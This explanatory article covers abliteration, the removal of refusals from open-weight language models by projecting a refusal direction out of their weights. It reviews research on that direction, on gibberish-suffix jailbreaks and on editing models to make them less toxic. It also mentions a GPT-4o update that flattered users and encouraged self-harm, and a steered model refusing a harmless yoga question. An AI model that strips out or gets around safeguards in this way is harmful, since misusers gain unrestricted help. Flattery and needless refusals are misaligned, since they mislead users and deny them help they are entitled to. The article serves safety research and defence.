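# Removing refusals from open-weight AI models by editing their internal representations

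## Open weights, refusals and edits inside a model

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Before releasing a model, a company usually trains it to decline requests that look harmful, such as those for help with a weapon or a computer attack. Researchers call this refusal. Anyone can download, run and change the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so users can remove its refusals. One method, called abliteration, does this without further training by editing the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that stand for a piece of text while the model processes it. Researchers have also used the same mathematical operation for other purposes, such as making a model less toxic.

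Removing refusals has greater consequences now that the models people can download are more capable. Leading closed models, which their owners keep on their own servers, are less than a year ahead of leading open-weight models on prominent benchmarks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts. The gap may be even smaller. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, had overall capabilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was then six months old.

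### What publishing the weights allows

Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. A model converts text into numbers, puts them through a long series of multiplications and additions with the weights, and produces a prediction of the next word. The program that does this is short and much the same from model to model, so anyone who has the weights effectively has the model. The weights come as an ordinary but large file. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the company's first open-weight language models since 2019. It lists the larger one at 116.8 billion parameters and 60.8 GiB. That model fits on a single 80 GB graphics processor, and the smaller one runs on machines with as little as 16 GB of memory. GLM-5.2 is far bigger, at 753 billion parameters and 1.51 terabytes, according to the software developer Simon Willison's *GLM-5.2 is probably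 the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (2026).

Most developers of open-weight models publish the weights but not the training data or training code, and some attach licence conditions that open-source software would not carry. The models are often called "open source", but for these reasons the term is usually wrong. The distinction hardly matters for removing refusals, because the weights alone are enough.

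Publishing a model's weights has benefits that come from the same access that makes removing refusals possible. A hospital can run a model on its own machines and keep its patients' records there. Developers can adapt a model to a language that the large companies neglect. Some research on how models work needs the weights, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, guidelines that the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai. A researcher who can only send questions to a company's server cannot inspect or edit the model.

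A developer cannot recall a model's weights after releasing them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this by comparing two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which ran on its own servers, and outside evaluation then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. A hosting site can delete its copy of a model, which makes the model harder for casual users to get, but copies already downloaded still work. The developer cannot repair those copies either, and if it publishes a corrected version, this protects only the people who choose to install it. Tse and colleagues describe this asymmetry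 as one of the defining features of the problem, since a company can release a closed model's weights at any later date but no one can withdraw them afterward.

Running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes expensive hardware and expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of frontier models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. This argument is reasonable for a 1.5-terabyte model, but it applies much less to models that run on a laptop. It also weakens once someone has modified a model, because that person can share the result with any number of others.

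### How refusals get into a model

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict text across an enormous collection of documents and gains most of its knowledge of subjects such as chemistry, programming and French grammar. During post-training, the developer trains it to be an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. Models usually learn to refuse in this second stage. The developer shows the model examples of harmful requests paired with suitable refusals, or has it learn from comparisons in which a refusal ranks above a harmful reply. For gpt-oss, OpenAI used deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers.

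Few companies disclose how much of a model's training concerns safety, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, published full details for its Olmo 3 models in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). Refusals were a small part of post-training, the short final stage. Pretraining used as many as 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). For the smaller version of the model that reasons step by step, the first round of post-training then used 2,268,468 example prompts, of which 89,642, or about 4%, were categorized as safety. In the next round, where the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers, safety prompts made up about 6% of 200,000. For the larger version, pretraining and the related early stages took roughly 47 days, and all of post-training took about nine.

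The claim that refusals are shallow is part of a wider idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge in pretraining and that post-training merely brings it out. Refusals are added late in training and with few resources, but that does not prove the claim. Critics of the hypothesis reply that performance on many tasks keeps improving through extensive post-training, which would be odd if the model already had the ability. Part of the disagreement comes from loosely defined terms, which Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) tried to make more precise in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They asked how short a program could be and still reach a given score on a task if it could use a pretrained model. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, was enough for a strong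 score. They tested mathematics, translation and instruction following, but not refusals.

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, examined safety training in Llama 2, a family of models from Meta. They froze every layer of the pretrained versions except the last, which converts the model's internal numbers into a choice of next word, and trained an adjustment to that layer to imitate the finished chat model. Such an adjustment can change which words come out but not the earlier processing of the question. On their tests, it reproduced the full effect of the safety training. Harmful answers to a set of harmful questions fell from 66% to zero in the smaller model and from 80% to zero in the larger, matching the chat versions. In mathematics, the same adjustment recovered only 58% of the improvement on average. The smaller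 model went from 3.7% of problems correct to 14.0%, while the chat version reached 23.0%.

Post-training can teach a model some things in depth, but refusal does not appear to be one of them. The experiment is limited as evidence about removal because Chen and colleagues did the reverse, adding refusals to a model that lacked them, and because the main results come from models that are now old. Still, the finding fits the order in which developers train models, and it explains why removing refusals changes which requests a model answers more than the knowledge it contains. Removing refusals lets a model output whatever it learned in pretraining but adds no knowledge, which is why some developers now pay attention to what goes into the pretraining data.

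### Safeguards in the weights and safeguards around them

A refusal is a model-level safeguard, which means it is part of the weights and is included when someone downloads them. A company that hosts a model can add system-level safeguards. It can filter requests and answers, check who its customers are, watch for patterns of abuse and close accounts, and it can tighten these measures when a new danger appears. Someone who downloads the weights gets none of these system-level safeguards. A developer may publish a filter along with the model, which Casper and colleagues consider worthwhile for people who want one, but users can leave it off. OpenAI warned businesses building on gpt-oss that in some settings they would have to add safeguards to match the protection in its hosted products.

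There are three ways to get past a model-level safeguard:

- Prompting, often called jailbreaking, means wording a request so that the model answers what it would normally decline. The weights stay as they were, and the trick can work on closed models too.
- Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new examples. It can remove refusals on purpose, and it can also wear them down by accident when the examples are harmless and the person training the model wants only a better legal or medical assistant.
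- Representation editing changes a model's behaviour by altering directions inside it, without retraining it on examples. Abliteration is representation editing that removes refusals from the weights.

Most published safety tests, including CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2, try only prompting. The unmodified model refused most openly malicious requests about computer attacks, even when the testers used a publicly known jailbreak, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack on a software flaw without any stated bad intent. CAISI called its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because anyone running GLM-5.2 on their own machines can remove the refusals altogether. A good score against jailbreaks is useful to a company that rents out access to a model, but for a model that people download, it describes only the version the developer released.

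### Activations, directions and projection

Representation editing depends on how models store information. At each stage of processing, a model represents each token as a list of numbers called an activation. In gpt-oss-120b, the list has 2,880 entries, and the model revises it through 36 successive layers. Just as two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, 2,880 numbers fix a point in a space of 2,880 dimensions, and the arithmetic is the same in both.

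A direction is a line through this space along which one property varies. A text may lie far along the line for toxicity but hardly at all along the line for French. The idea that models encode meaningful properties in this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. It goes back to earlier systems that turned single words into lists of numbers, which could be added and subtracted with sensible results. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) summarises more recent work that found directions in language models for truthfulness, sentiment and refusal, and changed the models' behaviour by altering those directions. The hypothesis remains unproven for models in general, but it holds in enough cases for editing to work.

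Projection is the operation that deletes the part of an activation lying along a chosen direction. Two dimensions are enough to show it. Take the activation (2, 1) and the direction (0.6, 0.8). The direction has length 1, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and mathematicians call such a direction a unit direction. To find how far the activation extends along it, multiply the matching entries and add the results:

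2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0

This number is the component of the activation along the direction. The part to delete is therefore 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), and subtracting it leaves

(2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6)

Repeating the first step on the new activation gives 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0, so nothing remains along the chosen direction. The part of the activation at right angles to it is unchanged. In general, for an activation *a* and a unit direction *r*, the result is *a* − (*a* · *r*)*r*, where the dot stands for the multiplying and adding above. A model's software can make this subtraction each time the model runs, or someone can build it into the weights once, so that the edited parts of the model no longer produce anything along the direction. People can then copy and run the edited weights file like any other.

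The example also shows why edits can have side effects. Suppose that a second property, one the editor wants to keep, lies along the direction (1, 0). The original activation had a component of 2 along it, and after the edit only 0.8 is left. The second property has lost more than half its strength because its direction was not at right angles to the first property's direction. This also happens in real models, which represent more properties than they have dimensions. Many directions must therefore overlap, and an edit aimed at one property may disturb others. The size of the disturbance has to be measured in each case.

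The calculation is the same whatever the direction represents. If (0.6, 0.8) is the direction for toxicity, subtracting it makes a model less toxic; if it is the direction for refusal, the same subtraction makes a model stop declining harmful requests, as researchers reported in 2024. The editing method is therefore dual-use, a term that policy documents more often apply to a model's capabilities, such as knowledge that could help both a doctor and a poisoner. A developer who publishes a model's weights cannot allow one of these edits and prevent the other by withholding the mathematics, which is elementary linear algebra.

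Editing can also be used to try to restore refusals that have weakened after a model was fine-tuned on a specialised subject. The method in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) takes the refusal direction from the original model and writes it into the weights of the fine-tuned one, without any new training.

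## Projection used to make a model less toxic

Language models can reproduce toxic text, such as insults, slurs and threats, from the web pages they learn from. The usual remedy is further training. Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024) tried projection instead in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*. They looked for a few directions that separate toxic from ordinary text and removed them from the weights in one calculation. For a small model this took about 16 seconds, compared with about three minutes for further training.

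### How the edit works

The edit starts from pairs of short texts that Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) created for a separate experiment in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They took sentences from Wikipedia and had a model continue each one twice, once normally and once with a classifier steering it toward toxic words. Uppaal and colleagues ran both versions through the model they wanted to edit, recorded the activations at each layer and subtracted one set from the other.

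They assumed that an activation is roughly a sum of parts:

- toxic text = common words + toxicity + subject + noise
- ordinary text = common words + subject + noise

Subtraction cancels the topic the two texts share, but it does not fully cancel the component for common words, because its size differs between the texts. The researchers therefore averaged the activations of the ordinary texts and used projection to remove this average's direction from every difference. When they translated the average back into vocabulary, the closest matches were "the", "and" and punctuation marks, which a model needs to write any sentence.

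Singular value decomposition, a standard method in linear algebra, then separates what remains into perpendicular directions, ordered from the one along which the pairs differ most. The top few directions make up the toxic subspace. In GPT-2 medium, a small OpenAI model from 2019, the researchers kept two directions out of 1,024 dimensions, and in larger models they kept ten. The first two directions in GPT-2 matched swear words. The third and fourth matched subjects such as politics, which the edit should preserve.

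The last step changes the weights. If **v**₁ to **v**ₖ are the toxic directions, each of length 1, the edit is

P = **v**₁**v**₁ᵀ + … + **v**ₖ**v**ₖᵀ

W(edited) = (I − P) W(original)

Here P picks out the part of an activation that lies in the toxic subspace, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves an activation unchanged. This is the subtraction from the earlier worked example, done once for each direction and built into the weights. Uppaal and colleagues applied it to the later layers' feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately and add the result to its activation. They did not edit the attention blocks, which carry information between tokens, so those blocks can still add to an activation along the toxic directions.

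### Results on five models

To measure toxicity, the researchers gave each model 1,199 prompts known to draw extremely toxic text from language models and scored the continuations with a classifier. They also measured perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts ordinary text. A perplexity of 30 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens. For comparison, they trained the same models with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way of training on pairs of better and worse answers. They used 2,000 pairs for DPO and 500 for the edit.

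| Model | Toxicity, original | Toxicity after DPO | Toxicity after the edit | Perplexity, original | Perplexity after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 48.0% | 36.4% | 26.8% | 29.7 | 32.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.5% | 36.4% | 30.4% | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned as an assistant | 33.5% | 24.0% | 26.0% | 8.2 | 8.8 |
| OPT 6.7B | 46.5% | 45.3% | 43.5% | 14.7 | 13.8 |
| GPT-J 6B | 45.3% | 43.7% | 37.4% | 13.2 | 14.5 |

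The edit reduced toxicity more than DPO did in four of the five models. Toxicity fell by 44% in GPT-2 but only about 6% in OPT. On seven tests of general ability, the average score of each of the four larger models changed by less than one percentage point, though some individual scores fell more. Mistral 7B dropped from 74.0% to 71.0% on a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, and from 83.8% to 81.8% on yes-or-no reading questions.

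A lower toxicity score can also come from a broken model. When Uppaal and colleagues skipped the step that protects common words, GPT-2's toxicity fell to 9.9%, well below the figure in the table, but its perplexity rose to 94.9 and it wrote nonsense. The choice of layers also matters, since editing only GPT-2's early layers raised its toxicity to about 75%. In a plain-language summary of the work, Uppaal, Dey and colleagues (2025) write that removing too few directions leaves toxicity behind, while removing too many makes the model lose useful abilities.

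### What preference training leaves in place

Lee and colleagues had made their text pairs to find out what DPO changes inside GPT-2 medium. They first trained a simple classifier on 561,808 labelled internet comments to recognise toxicity from the model's activations, which it did with 94% accuracy. This gave them a toxic direction, and they used it to find individual vectors in the weights that make toxic words more likely. DPO then cut the model's toxicity from 0.453 to 0.208 on a scale from 0 to 1. (They used a different classifier from Uppaal and colleagues, so the two sets of scores are not comparable.)

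DPO had hardly changed the toxic vectors. Many tiny adjustments in earlier layers had shifted the activations so that the prompts triggered those vectors less strongly. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO had bypassed the model's toxic capability without deleting it. They confirmed this by restoring the toxicity to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO.

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) corrected part of this explanation. In four models, including GPT-2 medium and Llama 3.1 8B, the weaker triggering of toxic vectors accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect. The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons in the feed-forward blocks. Slightly more than half of the neurons moved the activations away from toxicity and the others moved them toward it, leaving a modest net reduction. This changes the account of where DPO acts, but it does not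 suggest that DPO deletes anything, since the toxic vectors in all four models were still almost identical before and after training.

Projection alters the weights that write toxic words, so it intervenes more directly than DPO. But it falls far short of deleting toxicity, as the scores in the table show. An edited Mistral 7B could still explain the history of a swear word when asked. Uppaal and colleagues rightly count this as a strength, since a model that did not recognise abuse would be of little use to a forum moderator.

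Some newer training methods target the internal representations that DPO leaves in place. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) trains a second network to predict from the language model's activations whether a token comes from toxic or acceptable text, and trains the language model to make that prediction impossible. The objective also penalises changes to the language model's original predictions on acceptable text. This method needs full training, so it is slower and more complex than a single projection.

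### Newer models and side effects

The models in the table date from 2019 to 2023. Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Projecting Out the Malice*, repeated the edit on newer models and found that it did more damage. In Llama 3.1 8B, toxicity fell from 0.427 to 0.296, but the fluency score fell from 5.44 to 4.24. DPO did better on both measures, with toxicity of 0.275 and fluency of 5.28. In Qwen3 14B, the edit beat DPO on toxicity (0.227 against 0.292) but again produced less fluent text. The paper proposes a rival version of the edit, and researchers often tune a rival's method less carefully than their own, so the true damage may be smaller.

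They based their version on the observation that directions from a model's middle layers usually matched toxic words, while those from early and late layers often did not. They pooled the directions from every layer, kept the ones closest to a list of offensive words and used the same subspace throughout the model. On Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced toxicity to 0.245 and kept fluency at 5.17. Removing more directions reduced toxicity further but still raised perplexity.

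As a check, Duan and colleagues also removed a random subspace of the same size. In Qwen3 8B, this barely changed toxicity, which went from 0.452 to 0.462, but it raised perplexity from 10.6 to 13.8. The reduction in toxicity therefore depends on choosing the right directions, though removing even random ones does some harm.

Having Qwen3 8B check its own answers for harmful content is much simpler and worked about as well in the same tests. It lowered toxicity to 0.243, compared with 0.253 for the new edit and 0.317 for the edit by Uppaal and colleagues, and left perplexity almost unchanged. This is a good reason for a company that hosts a model to prefer the check, but the check is a system-level safeguard, so it is not included when the weights are distributed.

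There is little evidence about the side effects of editing models in general. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 ways of improving a model's behaviour without training it. Researchers had rarely checked these methods for side effects such as refusing harmless requests, and had tried only about half of them on models above roughly 12 billion parameters. In Si and colleagues' own tests, methods that edit activations often made models more truthful and less biased but also less useful. They did not test edits to the weights, which they said mainly filter toxic language, so their results do not show how well the edit by Uppaal and colleagues would perform.

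Methods other than projection can also appear to reduce toxicity when they make a model produce nonsense. Knowledge editing, a related family of methods, changes selected weights, typically to correct a fact. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026) reports that when such edits were used to reduce toxicity, low toxicity scores often reflected degenerate text. The edits worked reliably only for certain models and some languages, and only when they targeted a few kinds of toxicity at once.

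### What counts as toxic

All of these results depend on a rather coarse idea of toxicity, so a model could write something cruel in polite language and still do well. The directions match swear words, and the new edit by Duan and colleagues uses a list of offensive words to choose among them. The classifier in their tests scores only the first ten tokens of each continuation.

The training pairs are also imperfect. Uppaal and colleagues acknowledge that some of the texts labelled toxic are not toxic, and one example they print reports the cancellation of a netball tournament. Lee and colleagues noticed that one of their toxic directions was strongly gendered. The words closest to it included "girlfriends" and terms for women's bodies, which they attributed to their data and the model. Deleting such a direction could make a model worse at discussing subjects such as breast cancer or contraception.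 Perplexity on Wikipedia articles might not reveal this, so the editor would need to test those subjects separately.

### Little data and no built-in purpose

The edit needs few examples. With 50 pairs, it reduced GPT-2's toxicity from 48.0% to 30.6%, while DPO reduced it only to 47.4% with the same pairs. With five pairs, the edit reduced toxicity to about 41%, although results from so few varied widely between runs. Increasing the number of pairs from 500 to 1,000 made almost no difference.

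Uppaal and colleagues explain the gap by comparing the edit with the first step of DPO. In a simplified model with a single layer of weights, that step also depends on differences between toxic and ordinary activations, but it mixes the toxic directions with common words and noise. DPO needs many examples to average out the noise, whereas singular value decomposition extracts the strongest directions at once. In GPT-2, they found that the first DPO updates overlapped with the toxic subspace far more than they would by chance, and that the overlap grew with more data. However, the comparison covers only the first step, and full DPO training has the scattered effects that Yang and colleagues described.

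The edit also works when many of the labels are wrong, which is common in this kind of data because people disagree about what is offensive. Uppaal and colleagues swapped the toxic and non-toxic labels on half of 500 pairs. Training with DPO on these pairs left GPT-2 more toxic than before, at 51.4%. The edit still reduced toxicity to 28.2%, compared with 26.8% when the labels were correct.

Swapping a pair's labels reverses the sign of its difference, so (3, 1) becomes (−3, −1), which lies on the same line. The directions depend on each difference **t** only through **tt**ᵀ, and (−**t**)(−**t**)ᵀ = **tt**ᵀ. The labels still have a small influence because the step that protects common words averages the texts labelled non-toxic. But toxic and non-toxic texts have nearly the same average, so even swapping every label gives essentially the same edit.

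Projection deletes whatever most consistently separates two sets of texts, so the editor's choice of texts decides what is removed. Reversing the labels on the texts does not reverse the goal, as it does in preference training, where the labels determine which kind of text the model learns to favour. Uppaal and colleagues also applied projection to a broader preference for helpful and harmless answers, using 500 pairs that illustrated it. An AI judge preferred the edited Mistral 7B's answers to the original's 78.2% of the time, compared with 74.1% for DPO.

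## The 2024 finding that refusal depends on one direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that in each of 13 open-weight chat models, one direction in the model's internal representations largely controlled whether it refused. Deleting this direction by projection made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

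### Two tests of the same direction

The models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3) and had 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. Some had learned to refuse from example answers and others from comparisons between better and worse answers. The result held in all of them, so it is unlikely to be due to a quirk of one company's training.

In the first test, the researchers gave each model 100 harmful instructions, including one to write a defamatory article about a US president. They searched the replies for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry". Because a reply can avoid those phrases and still be useless, they also used a classifier to detect harmful content. The unedited models refused nearly every request. With the direction deleted, they refused far fewer and produced much more harmful content.

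The second test used 100 harmless instructions, which the models normally followed. When the researchers added the direction to the activations, the models began to refuse. When asked for three physical benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide them because yoga can be dangerous.

To show that the direction causes refusal, the researchers had to change the model's activations along it while keeping the request the same. Comparing activations on harmful and harmless requests would not have been enough, because these requests also differ in vocabulary and subject, and those differences might appear along a direction that has no effect on the model's answer.

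Each test also rules out an explanation that the other leaves open. Damage to the model could explain why deleting the direction stops refusals, but not why adding it makes the model refuse a question about yoga in fluent sentences. If adding the direction caused refusals only by a route that the model never normally uses, deleting it would have left ordinary refusals intact. Together, the tests suggest that the direction is close to both necessary and sufficient for refusal in these models.

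The direction also helps explain some jailbreaks that don't change the weights. Attackers can sometimes get past refusals by adding a string of apparent gibberish to a request. In Qwen 1.8B, one such string reduced the activations' component along the refusal direction to about the level seen with harmless requests, while a random string of the same length did not. This evidence comes from one small model and one string.

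The edit had less effect on Llama 2 models when the test included their developer's written safety instructions. On a second set of 159 harmful requests, the edited Llama 2 models gave harmful answers only 4% to 23% of the time with those instructions, while the edited Qwen models did so 78% to 84% of the time, up from 7% to 10% before the edit. Most of this gap disappeared without the instructions, which anyone who downloads the model can leave out.

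The evidence for sufficiency has held up less well since. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) repeated the second test on two other models. At the strength Arditi and colleagues used, Qwen3 14B refused 33% of harmless requests and Mistral 7B refused none. At double that strength, 91% of Qwen3's output was unusable, and Mistral still refused only 6% of requests.

### Willingness and competence

Whether a model attempts a task is a separate matter from whether it can do the task well. Arditi and colleagues checked the second by giving the original and edited models the same standard tests. These are the scores, in percent, for the largest model in each family, before and after the edit:

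| Model | General knowledge | School science | Maths word problems | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 51.7 → 51.8 | 51.5 → 51.7 | 32.0 → 31.3 | 47.1 → 44.7 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 64.9 → 65.6 | 65.0 → 65.5 | 55.4 → 51.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 63.0 → 63.1 | 65.4 → 65.2 | 53.0 → 54.5 | 52.8 → 51.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 71.8 → 71.5 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 67.6 → 67.2 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 56.4 → 55.0 |

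No score in the first three subjects changed by more than 1.5 points, and several rose slightly. Scores on the truthfulness test fell in every model. That test includes questions about conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the topics models learn to refuse, so it may partly measure refusal.

The loss of truthfulness can be larger in other models. When Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues repeated the edit on Gemma 2 9B in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), its truthfulness score fell from 61.1% to 52.8%. Directions they found by another method reduced the loss by about 40% on average across seven models, so some of the damage comes from an imprecise edit and can be avoided while still removing refusals.

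Siu, Pavlovich and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence in models that act as agents, carrying out tasks with software tools. In *Refusal Steering Creates Capable and Dangerous Agents*, four families of open-weight models largely kept their general knowledge and accuracy in using tools after losing their refusals.

Removing refusals adds no knowledge, so a model that knows little chemistry will still give poor instructions for making a poison. Arditi and colleagues used a classifier that judged whether an answer's content was harmful, not whether its instructions would work, so a high score does not mean that a model could help someone cause serious harm. But a capable model keeps its capabilities after the edit. To learn how dangerous an open-weight model could be, a developer has to test it with its refusals removed.

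In Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a US counterterrorism research consortium, describes edited models that respond to violent plans with cheerful enthusiasm. He worries that this could encourage an isolated person to act. That could happen even if the model's practical advice was bad.

### One direction or several

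Wollschläger and colleagues disputed the idea of a single direction. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found whole regions of directions that control refusal. They call these regions cones. If **b**₁ and **b**₂ are two directions at right angles, the cone they form contains every mixture

λ₁**b**₁ + λ₂**b**₂, where λ₁ and λ₂ are zero or greater and at least one is positive.

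In two dimensions, a cone is a wedge. Every model they tested had refusal cones with up to five dimensions, although many directions in the larger cones worked poorly.

A cone could still reflect a single mechanism that responds to many similar edits. Even directions at right angles may not work separately, because a model's later layers can mix what its earlier layers kept apart. Deleting one direction early in the model weakened another at right angles to it in later layers. The researchers therefore set a stricter condition they call representational independence, which requires that deleting either direction leave the other's presence in the activations unchanged at every layer. They found several directions that approximately met this condition and still affected refusal. Each new one tended to have less effect than the last, but in Gemma 2 2B, deleting several together had more effect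 than deleting one, as would be expected if they acted separately.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) partly reconciled the two accounts in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. They studied 11 categories of refusal, including refusals of crime-related requests, questions with missing information and requests that treat the model as a human. They compared the categories' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6, so the directions were related but clearly distinct.

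Adding almost any of these directions nevertheless made the model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. The style of the refusals differed. One direction, for example, produced reminders that the model is not human, and another produced short expressions of confusion. Joad and colleagues describe this shared effect as a single control knob, and they traced it to a core of internal features that the categories share. But the direction for incomplete questions had almost no effect on refusal rates in Qwen 7B, and deleting the safety direction left about 30% to 50% of refusals in the categories unrelated to safety. The study covers only three models, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

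The evidence supports a weaker version of the 2024 claim. One direction can be enough to control most safety refusals in many models, but it is not the only direction that can do this, and it does not control every kind of refusal.

If refusal depends on a single direction, an attacker can disable it by deleting that direction. A developer could try to protect the model by making refusal depend on more of it, then delete the direction to test whether this had worked. If there are several directions, passing this test proves much less, because an attacker could delete a different one. Having several directions does not necessarily make a model safer. Refusals would survive the loss of any one direction if the others acted as backups, but Wollschläger and colleagues found many directions whose deletion was enough to defeat refusal.

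### Recognising harm without refusing

Arditi and colleagues named the refusal direction for its effect and did not determine what it represents. They noted that it might represent "harm" or "danger", in which case deleting it would remove a model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a direction for harmfulness separate from the one for refusal. To distinguish harmfulness from refusal, they studied cases in which models mistakenly answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. Activations at the end of the user's request grouped by whether the request was harmful, while those just before the reply began grouped by whether the model would refuse.

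The researchers then took harmless requests and added a question asking whether the request could cause harm. A model would normally answer "No". Pushing its activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The change to "Certainly" is strong evidence that the harmfulness direction is separate, since a direction that only triggered refusals would not produce that answer. The "No" is harder to interpret because the researchers counted it as a refusal word in this test, as one of them confirmed in a discussion of the experiment. A push toward refusal might therefore produce "No" whatever the model's assessment of harm.

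Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests, which barely affected the harmfulness signal. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found the signal in activations while models were writing harmful answers, even when a jailbreak had hidden the harm in the original request. The harmfulness and refusal directions were separate in five model families, but not at every layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, they were close together in the middle layers and diverged in the late ones.

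*Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) found a similar gap outside safety, in how 11 models process maths and coding questions that have no possible answer. The direction that marked a question as impossible was almost at right angles to the safety-refusal direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.087. The models rarely used standard refusal language for these questions, even when their activations marked them as impossible.

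A model that has lost its refusals may therefore still contain the information needed to detect a harmful request. Defenders could monitor the harmfulness signal directly instead of relying on the model to refuse.

### Protective uses

Zhao and colleagues built such a monitor, called Latent Guard. On harmful requests disguised with persuasive language, it reached 75% accuracy with Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model that Meta trained to detect unsafe content. It remained effective after fine-tuning had removed a model's refusals. However, it is a system-level safeguard, so a person misusing a downloaded model can leave it off.

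Developers can also use the finding to reduce needless refusals, such as a refusal to explain how to kill a computer process. Joad and colleagues found that deleting the safety direction brought refusals of harmless requests close to zero but also removed most justified safety refusals. Comparing the refusal and harmfulness signals is more precise, because a strong refusal signal without a matching harmfulness signal suggests that the model is about to refuse a reasonable request.

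Strengthening refusal has the opposite problem, because a model can score perfectly on harmful requests by refusing everything. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which edits a limited set of weights to make refusal more selective, accounts for this by adjusting the competing methods until they refuse harmful requests at similar rates, then comparing how many harmless requests they refuse.

Chua and colleagues trained models to produce the harmfulness and refusal signals together when a request is harmful, so that suppressing only one would not be enough to prevent a refusal. This cut the average success rate of four jailbreaks by a factor of 4.67 in Llama 3.1 8B and 4.75 in Qwen 2.5 7B, and both models refused fewer harmless requests. The researchers designed the method against people who change their prompts and explicitly excluded people who edit the weights, so these results do not show that it would protect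 an open-weight model from abliteration.

### Whether to publish the finding

Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that their method made refusals easier to remove. It could modify a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $5 of computing and, unlike fine-tuning, needed no examples of harmful answers. But they judged that it "does not substantially alter the risk profile of open sourcing models", because people already knew how to remove refusals by fine-tuning. They also argued that policymakers and researchers needed to know how fragile existing safeguards were before models became more dangerous.

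This was a reasonable argument about marginal risk in 2024. The pretrained models, which had no safety training, were already public too. Earlier studies had found directions related to harmfulness and used them to change models' behaviour, so another group might well have soon made the same discovery. Keeping it secret would also have left developers too confident in refusals, and the protective methods above build on the same line of research.

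The case against publication is that a cheaper and easier way to remove refusals can matter a great deal, even if fine-tuning could already remove them. Fine-tuning takes some skill and suitable data, which keeps many people from trying it. According to Michigan Public, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed about 600 abliterated models in 2024 and more than 6,000 by May 2026, and they outnumbered models whose safeguards people had removed in other ways. Software had automated the process by then. Computer security researchers often tell a company about a flaw privately and wait for a repair before they publish. This would help much less here, because a repair would not reach the copies people already have.

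The growth in uploads suggests that the 2024 statement gave too little weight to convenience, but it does not show how much harm followed or how many of the uploaded models people would otherwise have made by fine-tuning. Researchers also have to make the argument about existing methods again for each new paper, since a later method might be more effective or damage the model less.

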